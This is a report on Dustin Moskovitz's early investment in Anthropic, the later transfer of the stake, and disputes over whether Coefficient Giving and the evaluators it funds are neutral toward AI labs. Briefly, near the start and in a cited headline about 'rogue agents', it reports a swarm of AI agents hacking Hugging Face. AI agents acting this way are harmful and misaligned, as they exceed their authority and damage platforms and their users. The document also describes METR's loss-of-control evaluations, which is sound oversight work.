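# Dustin Moskovitz's Early Investment in Anthropic and the Dispute over Open Philanthropy's Neutrality

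## The 2021 investment and the people and organisations behind it

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, was one of the first investors in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is the largest funder of AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most capable models. AI safety groups spend much of their time testing these companies' models, criticising their plans and arguing for laws to bind them. Since at least 2023, critics have asked whether a funder whose main donor invested in one of these labs can be neutral about any of them.

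Groups funded by Coefficient Giving sometimes assess AI labs directly. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One of them, Redwood Research, had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

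### How the money moves

Moskovitz joined Facebook full time in 2004 and later co-founded Asana, a software company he ran until 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's short biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*. Politico put his net worth at nearly $19 billion in 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington.

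In 2011 he and Tuna founded Good Ventures, a private foundation in San Francisco. Its tax filings, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica in *Good Ventures Foundation*, show assets of $27 million in June 2013 and $7.9 billion in June 2024. Tuna is its president and Moskovitz is its secretary and treasurer, both unpaid.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between this foundation and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent of GiveWell in June 2017. It remained tied to its donors, who still sit on its boards.

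Coefficient Giving's staff investigate possible grantees and recommend sums, and a separate legal entity, such as Good Ventures, awards the grants. *Our Structure*, published by Coefficient Giving, lists other such entities, including a public charity, an affiliated organisation with the tax status of a social welfare group, and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors suggest where the money goes. The staff who investigate and recommend grants mostly work for a company, Coefficient Giving LLC. Tuna chairs its four-member board, which also includes Moskovitz, chief executive Alexander Berger and GiveWell co-founder Elie Hassenfeld. The couple also hold two of the four board seats at a sister organisation for research. Good Ventures' 2024 filing lists them as two of its three directors.

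Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants, and Good Ventures, which pays for them, are legally separate, but the same two people help govern both. The legal separation therefore cannot, by itself, shield the people who pick grants from Moskovitz's interests, though this does not mean that he picks grants himself.

Donors other than Good Ventures have begun to provide a significant share of Coefficient Giving's funding. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that they contributed over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025. Good Ventures provided roughly four fifths. Coefficient Giving funds malaria control, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing as well as AI work, but its grants for technical AI safety research more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Smith reported in September 2026 that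 its total giving was on track for $2 billion in 2026.

The best available estimate of Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders posted in mid-2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many early AI safety donors belong to it. The bulletin lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving for 2025, out of about $550 million from all funders, which is a little over 70 per cent.

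That figure could be too high or too low. The compiler counted only the grants that Coefficient Giving had made public, may have counted some money twice where one funder gave to another, and guessed many of the entries. The table also leaves out what the labs and governments themselves spend on safety.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, put the point more strongly in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), writing that in AI safety the organisation gives at least ten times as much as any other funder "in almost all cases". The qualification is needed because Longview Philanthropy, the next largest entry in the bulletin, is listed at $60 million, nearer a seventh of the organisation's figure. Lewars also runs his own fund and declared an interest in seeing donors spread their money.

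Coefficient Giving's share may already be shrinking. The bulletin's projections for 2026 are $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, $350 million for Longview and $250 million for the new OpenAI Foundation, which would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to about 56 per cent.

### The Series A

Anthropic's founders were a group of OpenAI employees who left in late 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial. Dario Amodei became Anthropic's chief executive and his sister Daniela its president. On 28 May 2021 the company announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to investors (Anthropic, 2021).

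Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Anthropic also named James McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and the former Google executive Eric Schmidt as participants, along with unnamed "others". The money was for computationally intensive research on large AI systems that people could steer and interpret. In May 2021 Anthropic had not announced a product, and Dario Amodei said that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term".

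Moskovitz took part as a private investor. The announcement names him but neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures, and he has since described the decision as the couple's own. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the New York Times in November 2026. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes the report at length on LessWrong, the other main forum where the AI safety movement argues about its funders. The investment was a purchase of shares and involved no Open Philanthropy grant. Critics who write that "Open Philanthropy invested in Anthropic" are therefore wrong about the buyer, although Open Philanthropy depended on Moskovitz for most of its money.

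No primary source has turned up for how much Moskovitz invested. The announcement shows only that it was less than the round's $124 million total, since at least four others also invested. Estimates of his percentage stake in Anthropic circulate online, as do accounts that he також took part in an earlier seed round, a smaller fundraising that often comes before a Series A. Neither has a primary source, so both are best treated as hearsay. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, the Times reported that the stake would be worth billions of dollars and that the couple had moved it to a nonprofit in early 2025.

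Moskovitz also served as an observer on Anthropic's board, according to the same Times report, which described the role as "a nonvoting board member". That description is slightly loose, because an observer is not a director. Observers attend board meetings and usually see the papers, so they can try to persuade the directors, but they cannot vote on decisions or block them. The report does not give the dates of Moskovitz's service, so it is unclear how much of Anthropic's growth into a frontier lab he saw as an observer.

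Moskovitz was one of several AI safety donors in the round. Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the bulletin. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic, gave about $30 million, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million. Including Coefficient Giving, funders linked to a named Series A investor account for about $475 million of the $550 million in the table.

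Investing in 2021 does not prove that any of them still holds shares. But if an early investment in Anthropic compromises a funder, a group that turned down Coefficient Giving on those grounds would have had to turn down most of the alternatives too. The investors and funders overlap because the people willing to back a company that put safety first in 2021 were largely the people who already gave money to AI safety.

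### Three other ties to the labs

Critics often conflate Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic with other links between Open Philanthropy and the AI labs. These links differ in who held the interest and whether money was involved, and evidence about one does not settle questions about the others.

Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, was one of four members of Anthropic's board at the time of Politico's investigation in 2023. Unlike Moskovitz, he had a vote. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Muehlhauser "holds no financial interest" in the company. If so, the concern in his case is that his loyalties might conflict, because a director normally has a duty to look after the company's interests, and Muehlhauser's other job was to recommend grants on how governments should regulate companies like Anthropic.

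Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy for years and was its director of AI strategy in 2023. He is married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a home with Dario Amodei. Daniela Amodei holds Anthropic shares as a co-founder, so Karnofsky's household had a financial interest in the company independent of Moskovitz's investment. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, where he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He then no longer had influence inside Open Philanthropy, but the question of neutrality still applies to his earlier decisions about AI grants.

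The oldest of the three ties is to OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the grant bought no shares. Levine described it to Politico as support for safety work and "not an equity investment". But the grant did bring influence. Under the partnership, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he stayed until 2021, and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Of all the ties, this one least supports the idea that Open Philanthropy favours Anthropic, since the money went to what is now Anthropic's chief competitor, four years before the Series A. But critics who object more to a closed circle of friends than to a shareholding can still cite it, because Dario Amodei was then a researcher at OpenAI and lived in the same house as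 Karnofsky, who was already engaged to Daniela Amodei.

Moskovitz also had a business link to OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016, according to Politico, and the two companies shared a board member.

Coefficient Giving also has a newer connection to Anthropic. Two months before the listing, Smith wrote that the organisation was a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of the main channels for the money that they and their colleagues give away. Asked about the impression that Coefficient Giving was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Because it hopes to advise Anthropic's newly rich staff, Coefficient Giving has a reason to stay on good terms with them that does not depend on Moskovitz or on who owns the 2021 shares.

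### Conflict, appearance and bias

Writers on medical ethics usually define a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest creates a risk of distorting a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the professional is trusted to serve, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a study. The secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, often money, though it can be a friend's success or a career. A person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong.

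A judge who owns shares in a company that is being sued has a conflict of interest as soon as the case arrives, even if the ruling turns out to be flawless. There is no appearance of a conflict if nobody knows about the shares, and the appearance can remain after the judge has sold them if the public has not heard. The ruling is biased if it came out differently because of the shares. That bias could work against the company, since a judge anxious to look impartial might treat it too harshly.

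Each of these requires different evidence. A share register is enough to establish the conflict. Appearance depends on what a reasonable outsider knows. Bias is by far the hardest to show, because it requires comparing the person's decisions with those they would have made without the shares.

Moskovitz had a conflict in this sense from 2021. He helped to govern an organisation that judges which AI safety work deserves funding, and he owned part of a company that some of that work could affect. In 2023 Levine rejected the suggestion that Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies amounted to a conflict, telling Politico that it was "misguided" to think the organisation, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". Levine may well have been right that they were not biased, but Moskovitz would still have had a conflict.

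Open Philanthropy told prospective donors that employees who investigate grants must disclose relationships that could lead to "actual or perceived conflicts of interest". It said they must also keep a list of their financial interests, relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and update it at least once a year. Under that rule, a grant investigator with Anthropic shares would have to declare them wherever they might overlap with the investigator's grants. The rule does not apply to Moskovitz, who is a donor and board member rather than a grant investigator.

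## What Moskovitz promised about the stake and what he did with it

The public record of how Moskovitz handled his stake in Anthropic consists of a promise to a reporter in 2023, a gift of shares in 2025 and a public criticism of the company on the day it listed in 2026.

### The promise of October 2023

Moskovitz told Politico that any monetary returns from Anthropic "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Amazon was then preparing to invest up to $4 billion in the company, and Google and others were discussing another $2 billion. The shares he had bought in 2021 were becoming very valuable.

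Moskovitz settled where the money would go, but he named no recipient and set no date for a sale. The couple still owned the shares, and nobody could have enforced the promise if they had changed their minds. Their record still makes it believable. In 2010 they joined the Giving Pledge, a public commitment by rich people to give away at least half their wealth. By November 2025 they had given away more than $4 billion, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025).

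A donor who plans to give away most of a fortune still has a reason to want it to grow, because a larger fortune pays for more grants. For Moskovitz, this was always a more plausible source of bias than personal enrichment. By directing the gains into philanthropy, he tied the budget for his causes, including AI safety, to how well Anthropic did.

Moskovitz also told Politico that his aim in investing "stems from the exact same place as our non-profit work", meaning the safety and security problems of powerful AI coming to market. He thought strategic investments could draw attention to those problems and help solve them. This is a reasonable answer to suspicions of greed but a weaker one to doubts about his neutrality, since a person who buys into one lab to make AI safer has already formed a view about which lab deserves support.

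### The transfer of early 2025

The couple then went further than they had promised and gave away the shares themselves. In November 2026, Mike Levine, who had answered Politico's questions for Open Philanthropy in 2023, told the New York Times on the couple's behalf that they had moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. They did this, he said, so that they would not personally profit from selling it on the public market. The Times called the move unusual. Levine declined to identify the nonprofit, according to the passage Matrice Jacobine quotes.

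Some secondary accounts date the transfer later, including the Longterm Wiki's profile of Moskovitz, which puts it in November 2025. That date probably comes from Coacci's Fortune article of 10 November 2025, which mentions the couple "moving a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle" but does not say when they did so. Early 2025 is the better date because it comes from the couple's spokesman.

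Accounts also differ on whether the $500 million was the couple's whole stake in Anthropic. Coacci's wording allows either reading. The Longterm Wiki calls it a "portion" and estimates the full holding at between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent of the company. At the top of that range, the couple would have owned about $1.5 billion of shares in March 2025 and given away only a third. But the Times reported that they had transferred "their Anthropic stake", without mentioning a remainder, and Levine's explanation would make little sense if they had kept most of it. They probably gave away the whole stake, though the published report does not quote Levine confirming this.

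### Who holds the shares now

Two months before the listing, Kevin Bass, a commentator who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), wrote that Moskovitz had put the stock into Good Ventures Foundation. He valued it at more than $7.7 billion and said it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He made these claims while attacking the independence of the groups that test Anthropic's models.

Bass may be right about the foundation. It is the couple's main charitable vehicle, and a gift of this size would not be unusual, since the returns that ProPublica compiled show it received contributions of more than $500 million in four of the six years to June 2024. His valuation of the stake does not support his claim, however, because anyone could reach a similar figure by scaling up $500 million in line with Anthropic's valuation between March 2025 and May 2026. Levine's later refusal to name the nonprofit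 is slight evidence against Bass, since a spokesman would have had little reason to withhold the name of a foundation already widely associated with the couple.

Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2025 is the document most likely to settle the question, because it covers the period of the transfer. Private foundations in the United States must publicly list their large donors and describe gifts of property such as shares, so the return should show any gift of Anthropic stock to Good Ventures. If the couple used a different kind of nonprofit, the gift would be harder to trace. Public charities and social welfare organisations can keep donors' names out of the public copy of their returns, and a donor-advised fund pools many donors' gifts under one sponsor.

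Anthropic's prospectus is less likely to name the nonprofit. A company going public has to list its directors and senior executives, anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of its voting shares, and anyone selling shares in the offering. A nonprofit that owned less than 1 per cent and kept its shares would not be in any of those groups. Until a filing or the couple names the nonprofit, the holder of the shares is unconfirmed.

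### The listing and the call to slow down

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the listing raised about $119.5 billion, including money from a private sale to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. About $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders who sold 23.6 million shares, and the rest went to the company.

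In a statement to the Times published that day, Moskovitz gave the couple's reasons for investing and also said, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." The Times reported that he had voiced similar worries in several social media posts.

The statement is evidence about Moskovitz's judgement, because someone whose public views followed the share price would have kept quiet. He called for something that would probably make the nonprofit's shares less valuable, at least in the short run, on the day when investors were paying most attention. The statement did not change who owned the shares or what anyone could do with them.

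Still, Moskovitz risked little by making the statement, because he was agreeing with the people whose work he funds. By then much of the AI safety movement had turned against the company. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) described more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing, and quoted the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler as saying that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". The statement also doesn't show how Moskovitz acted between 2021 and 2025, when he and Tuna owned the shares themselves.

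In its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it would slow down only if the whole industry did, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz added that the company's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Moskovitz also wanted every frontier lab to slow down, but he did not make Anthropic's restraint conditional on that of the others.

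### What the stake is worth

Nobody has published the number of shares, so any valuation has to start from Coacci's figure of $500 million. In March 2025, around the time of the transfer, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. If Coacci's figure was based on that valuation, the stake was about 0.81 per cent of the company. If it was based on twice that valuation, the percentage and every later figure below would halve.

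| Date | Value of Anthropic | Value of 0.81 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| May 2026, last private round | $965 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 19 November 2026, first day's close | $1.76 trillion | $14.3 billion |
| 3 December 2026, during trading | nearly $2.2 trillion | $17.9 billion |

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price. Nolan gave the company's value at that point. The December figure comes from *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (ABC Bourse, 2026), a French market report that listed the shares at $122.14.

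On the same day, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, put the company at $1.57 trillion with the shares at $118.86. That is some $600 billion less than the French report's value, and the small difference in share price cannot explain the gap. Dividing each value by its share price gives about 18 billion shares for the French report and 13.2 billion for the Chinese one. The smaller count probably leaves out some classes of share, or shares promised to employees. The larger count is the better match for a percentage that starts from a private valuation, because private funding rounds normally count every promised share and the first day's figures also imply about 18 billion. With the smaller count, the stake would have been worth about $12.8 billion on 3 December.

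These values are too high because they ignore dilution, which reduces existing holders' share of a company whenever it issues new stock. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, selling about 6.7 per cent of the company. In the listing it issued another 1.42 billion shares, nearly 8 per cent of 18 billion. Those two sales alone would have cut a 0.81 per cent stake to about 0.70 per cent, worth $12.3 billion at the first day's close. Anthropic also raised money between March 2025 and May 2026, so the actual stake is probably smaller still.

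Even so, the shares had probably become worth more than all of Good Ventures Foundation's assets in June 2024, which totalled $7.9 billion. If the foundation holds the shares and its other assets have not changed much, Anthropic made up about 60 per cent of its portfolio at the end of the first day. The same calculation at the May valuation gives slightly under half, so Bass's claim that the stock was most of the portfolio was roughly right in September, if he had the right foundation.

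The share price has also moved a great deal, from a low of $73.85 in the week after the listing to a close of $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's news summary *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At 0.70 per cent, the nonprofit would own about 127 million shares, so each one-dollar change in the price would change the value of its stake by about $127 million. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research in all of 2025 came to $157 million.

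### Profit, control, dependence and access

Critics who object to "the stake" may worry that Moskovitz could gain personally, that he could control the shares, that the money for grants could depend on the share price, or that he could have influence inside Anthropic. The promise, the transfer and a possible sale affect these concerns differently.

| | 2023 promise | 2025 transfer | Selling the shares |
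|---|---|---|---|
| Personal profit | Ends only if he keeps it | Ends | Already ended |
| Control over the shares | No change | Depends on who runs the nonprofit | Ends |
| Grant money's dependence on the price | No change | No change | Ends |
| Influence as a board observer | No change | No change | No direct effect |

The transfer did most to address the concern about personal profit. American law forbids a charity from giving its assets to the people who run it, so the couple cannot take the shares back now that they have become valuable. They may have received a tax deduction, depending on the kind of nonprofit they used, but it would not grow if the share price rose later. If the couple gave away all their shares, any critic who says Moskovitz stands to make billions from Anthropic's listing is wrong.

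It is harder to judge who controls the shares while the nonprofit holding them remains unnamed. If it is Good Ventures Foundation, the couple can use their majority on its board to decide when to sell and how to vote. If it is a donor-advised fund, its sponsor legally makes those decisions, although sponsors usually follow their donors' advice. The decision to sell matters more than the votes, which have little influence. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and no holder of less than 1 per cent could outvote them.

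After the transfer, the money available for grants still depended on Anthropic's share price as much as before. A nonprofit with $12 billion of Anthropic stock can fund far more work than it could if the stock halved, whoever sits on its board. If the nonprofit is a private foundation, the link is tighter, because the law requires such foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. On $12 billion, that is about $600 million, compared with the $377 million that Good Ventures disbursed in the year to June 2024.

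Only a sale would end this, and only for the shares sold. The listing made selling much easier, because shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation, though early shareholders commonly agree to wait some months after a listing. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering. Even if all of those had belonged to the nonprofit, they would have been only about a fifth of its estimated holding. It may also have sold shares privately since early 2025. The Times wrote that the stake "would be worth billions of dollars today", which leaves open whether the nonprofit still has all of it.

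Moskovitz's access to the board didn't depend on who would receive the profits from his shares, so he could have kept attending meetings as an observer after giving them away. Only leaving the role would end that influence. The Times wrote in the past tense that he "served" as an observer, so he appears to have left, though not necessarily before the transfer.

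## Whether grants for AI policy and testing serve Anthropic's interests

Critics from outside the AI safety movement mostly accuse Moskovitz's philanthropy of working to Anthropic's advantage. They argue that its grants shape AI policy and model testing, that the resulting rules favour large labs, and that the grants therefore benefit the funder's stake in Anthropic. They often call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules end up serving the companies they should restrain.

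The claim that the funder gains is partly right. The couple gave the shares away in 2025, so a rising price no longer makes them richer, but it probably still gives their causes a bigger budget. Whether that matters depends on what the grants do.

### Fellows in Congress and grants to think tanks

The best-known version of the criticism is Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022. The three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government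 to license companies building advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows in January 2022. Its grant page lists all fifteen fellows and their hosts. Two worked in the Senate, three in federal agencies, and ten at think tanks and other nonprofits.

Think tanks received far more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation got $15.5 million in the spring of 2023, including $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend that money at his discretion. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $2.5 million that Matheny assigned to technology policy training and research for policymakers. In September 2023, Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,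 which can choose some of the company's directors. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

Several people at these organisations backed licensing. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, wrote a licensing proposal in April 2023 and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee. Paul Scharre also argued for it. Open Philanthropy had funded his work at another think tank in 2020. RAND said its rules stop funders from influencing its analysis.

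Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. This objection applies as much to a philanthropy whose main donor owns shares as to a company. Stretton also told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which was an overstatement because a philanthropy paid these fellows and most had no reported link to a lab. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Open Philanthropy's public list of names partly provides this, but it does not ensure that a senator's colleagues know who pays the person briefing them.

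Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said his organisation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Politico had found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed "ideological diversity". A programme that recruits this way can fill offices with like-minded people without telling them what to do, but people who worry about catastrophic risk do not necessarily want Anthropic to do well.

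Levine added that Open Philanthropy funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Outside policy work, it also gave Princeton University $863,143 for a benchmark led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about predictions of catastrophe, according to the grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. The grant shows that scepticism does not disqualify an applicant, but it is tiny compared with the money for CSET.

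### Whether rules for frontier labs protect them

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench a few leading companies, because few others could meet its requirements. She also feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from existing harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, worried that Congress would legislate on AI only once before losing interest.

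The labs could benefit from such a distraction even without a licensing law, if it spared them stricter rules on products they already sold. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can study both kinds of risk at once. Politico did not show that the fellows or the think tanks had stalled any bill on present harms, so the distraction remained plausible but unproven.

Levine dismissed the suggestion of a financial motive as "misguided" and argued that rules for frontier models would impose the highest costs on companies that "already have vast resources, like OpenAI and Anthropic". He said smaller firms and independent researchers would gain an advantage because their less dangerous systems would be exempt. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed, including Venkatasubramanian, who said that any limits on who could work on "risky" AI would put today's leading companies in the strongest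 position.

Both sides can be right, because they are thinking of different competitors. Suppose a law requires a licence for any model that costs more than $100 million to train. A start-up with a $5 million model is exempt, as Levine said. A rival that has raised enough to train a $150 million model must first get a licence that Anthropic already holds. That rival is the bigger threat to Anthropic's business, so the critics have the stronger argument about licensing.

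Levine's argument is stronger for rules that require disclosure but don't control who may enter the market. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but a new company can train a frontier model without the state's permission. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

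Anthropic did not publicly campaign for licensing. In June 2023 its co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". At the time, Alstott and Matheny of RAND supported licensing, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees were not simply promoting Anthropic's agenda. It is weaker evidence about who would have gained from licensing, since a company can profit from a law that one of its founders opposes, and a tweet takes little effort.

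### The claim that evaluators depend on Anthropic's share price

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. He gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started.

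Kevin Bass attacked the plan on X on 14 September. He described a loop in which a higher Anthropic share price enriches Good Ventures, Good Ventures funds METR and similar groups, and those groups cannot risk damaging the company. He thinks their warnings make AI look more powerful and frightening, which helps Anthropic sell its models and capture its regulators. He added that the same funders support the Tarbell Center, which he accused of placing alarming articles about AI in major publications.

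The loop requires Good Ventures to hold the shares, which is plausible but unconfirmed, and the value of those shares to determine how much money the safety groups receive. A higher price would probably mean more grants, but Bass wrote that the network would be "crippled or die" if Anthropic did. That is hard to believe, because Good Ventures already had billions before the couple gave the shares away. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the couple's Facebook fortune supplied the vast majority of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had directed since 2014. The article gives a more modest warning that if AI shares fell, the budget for scrutinising AI could shrink just as that scrutiny became more important.

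Tracing money from Good Ventures to a grantee is not simple. MATS's *Financial Transparency* reports that in 2025 MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, received about $4.6 million directly from Good Ventures and $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving through two large public charities. Anyone who looked only at Good Ventures' tax returns would miss the larger sum.

The published evidence does not support Bass's claim that METR depends on this money. METR says it runs on donations and names supporters including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, but the list ends with "many others", so either may have given METR money.

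In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) notes that Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. He accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but says it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects there was a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money on, but admits he cannot prove it.

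The sum matches a September 2025 grant in Coefficient Giving's records, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. The grant gave RAND $10 million over three years for "its work on Canary", a joint project with METR to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. METR said in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that about $17 million of the roughly $38 million first raised for the project would go to its own work. So METR could also have received part of the later grant, but the record mentions only RAND.

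METR's documented links to Anthropic's early investors involve people other than Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn, who led the Series A, gave METR $120,000 in 2025 plus $428,000 in matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of another Series A investor, among its supporters. Holden Karnofsky used to advise METR without pay, and METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses his financial interest in Anthropic through his wife.

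Bass also wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says that it has taken no funding from AI companies, and METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its founder, Barnes, described an earlier, looser rule in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* while raising money for METR. It was then open to gifts from lab employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR does accept large amounts of free model use from the labs, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. METR does depend on the companies it tests in this way, but it would do so even if Moskovitz had never invested in Anthropic.

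Bass would have had a stronger case against other organisations, such as Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and runs benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, but OpenAI was the company under investigation in the Hugging Face breach, so if Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic did bias Redwood, it would have made Redwood too harsh on Anthropic's rival.

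For the grants to serve Anthropic's interests, the evaluators would also have to go easy on the company. METR has criticised it publicly. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This counts against the claim that METR cannot risk criticising Anthropic, though an evaluator can fault an argument and still soften its overall verdict.

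### Whether independence rules should cover donors

Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes a version of the criticism that does not depend on anyone being biased. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then start supposedly independent evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charities, but he thinks this misses the point because the public must also be able to trust the arrangement.

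He is right that giving the shares away does not settle how the arrangement looks. Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. Anthropic's standard is narrower. Under it, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it does not mention their donors. In a follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found a similar gap in the standard that a group of evaluators had written for themselves, which lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Requiring evaluators to disclose their main donors' holdings would be an easy way to fix that.

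Funding from the labs would be worse than philanthropy. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

### The wider donor network

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, makes a broader political charge in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which describes a network of donors, fellowships and advocacy groups around Anthropic and Moskovitz, with Moskovitz at the centre. By the group's count, the network's donors have given $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion, so roughly six-sevenths of the money in the title has yet to be given.

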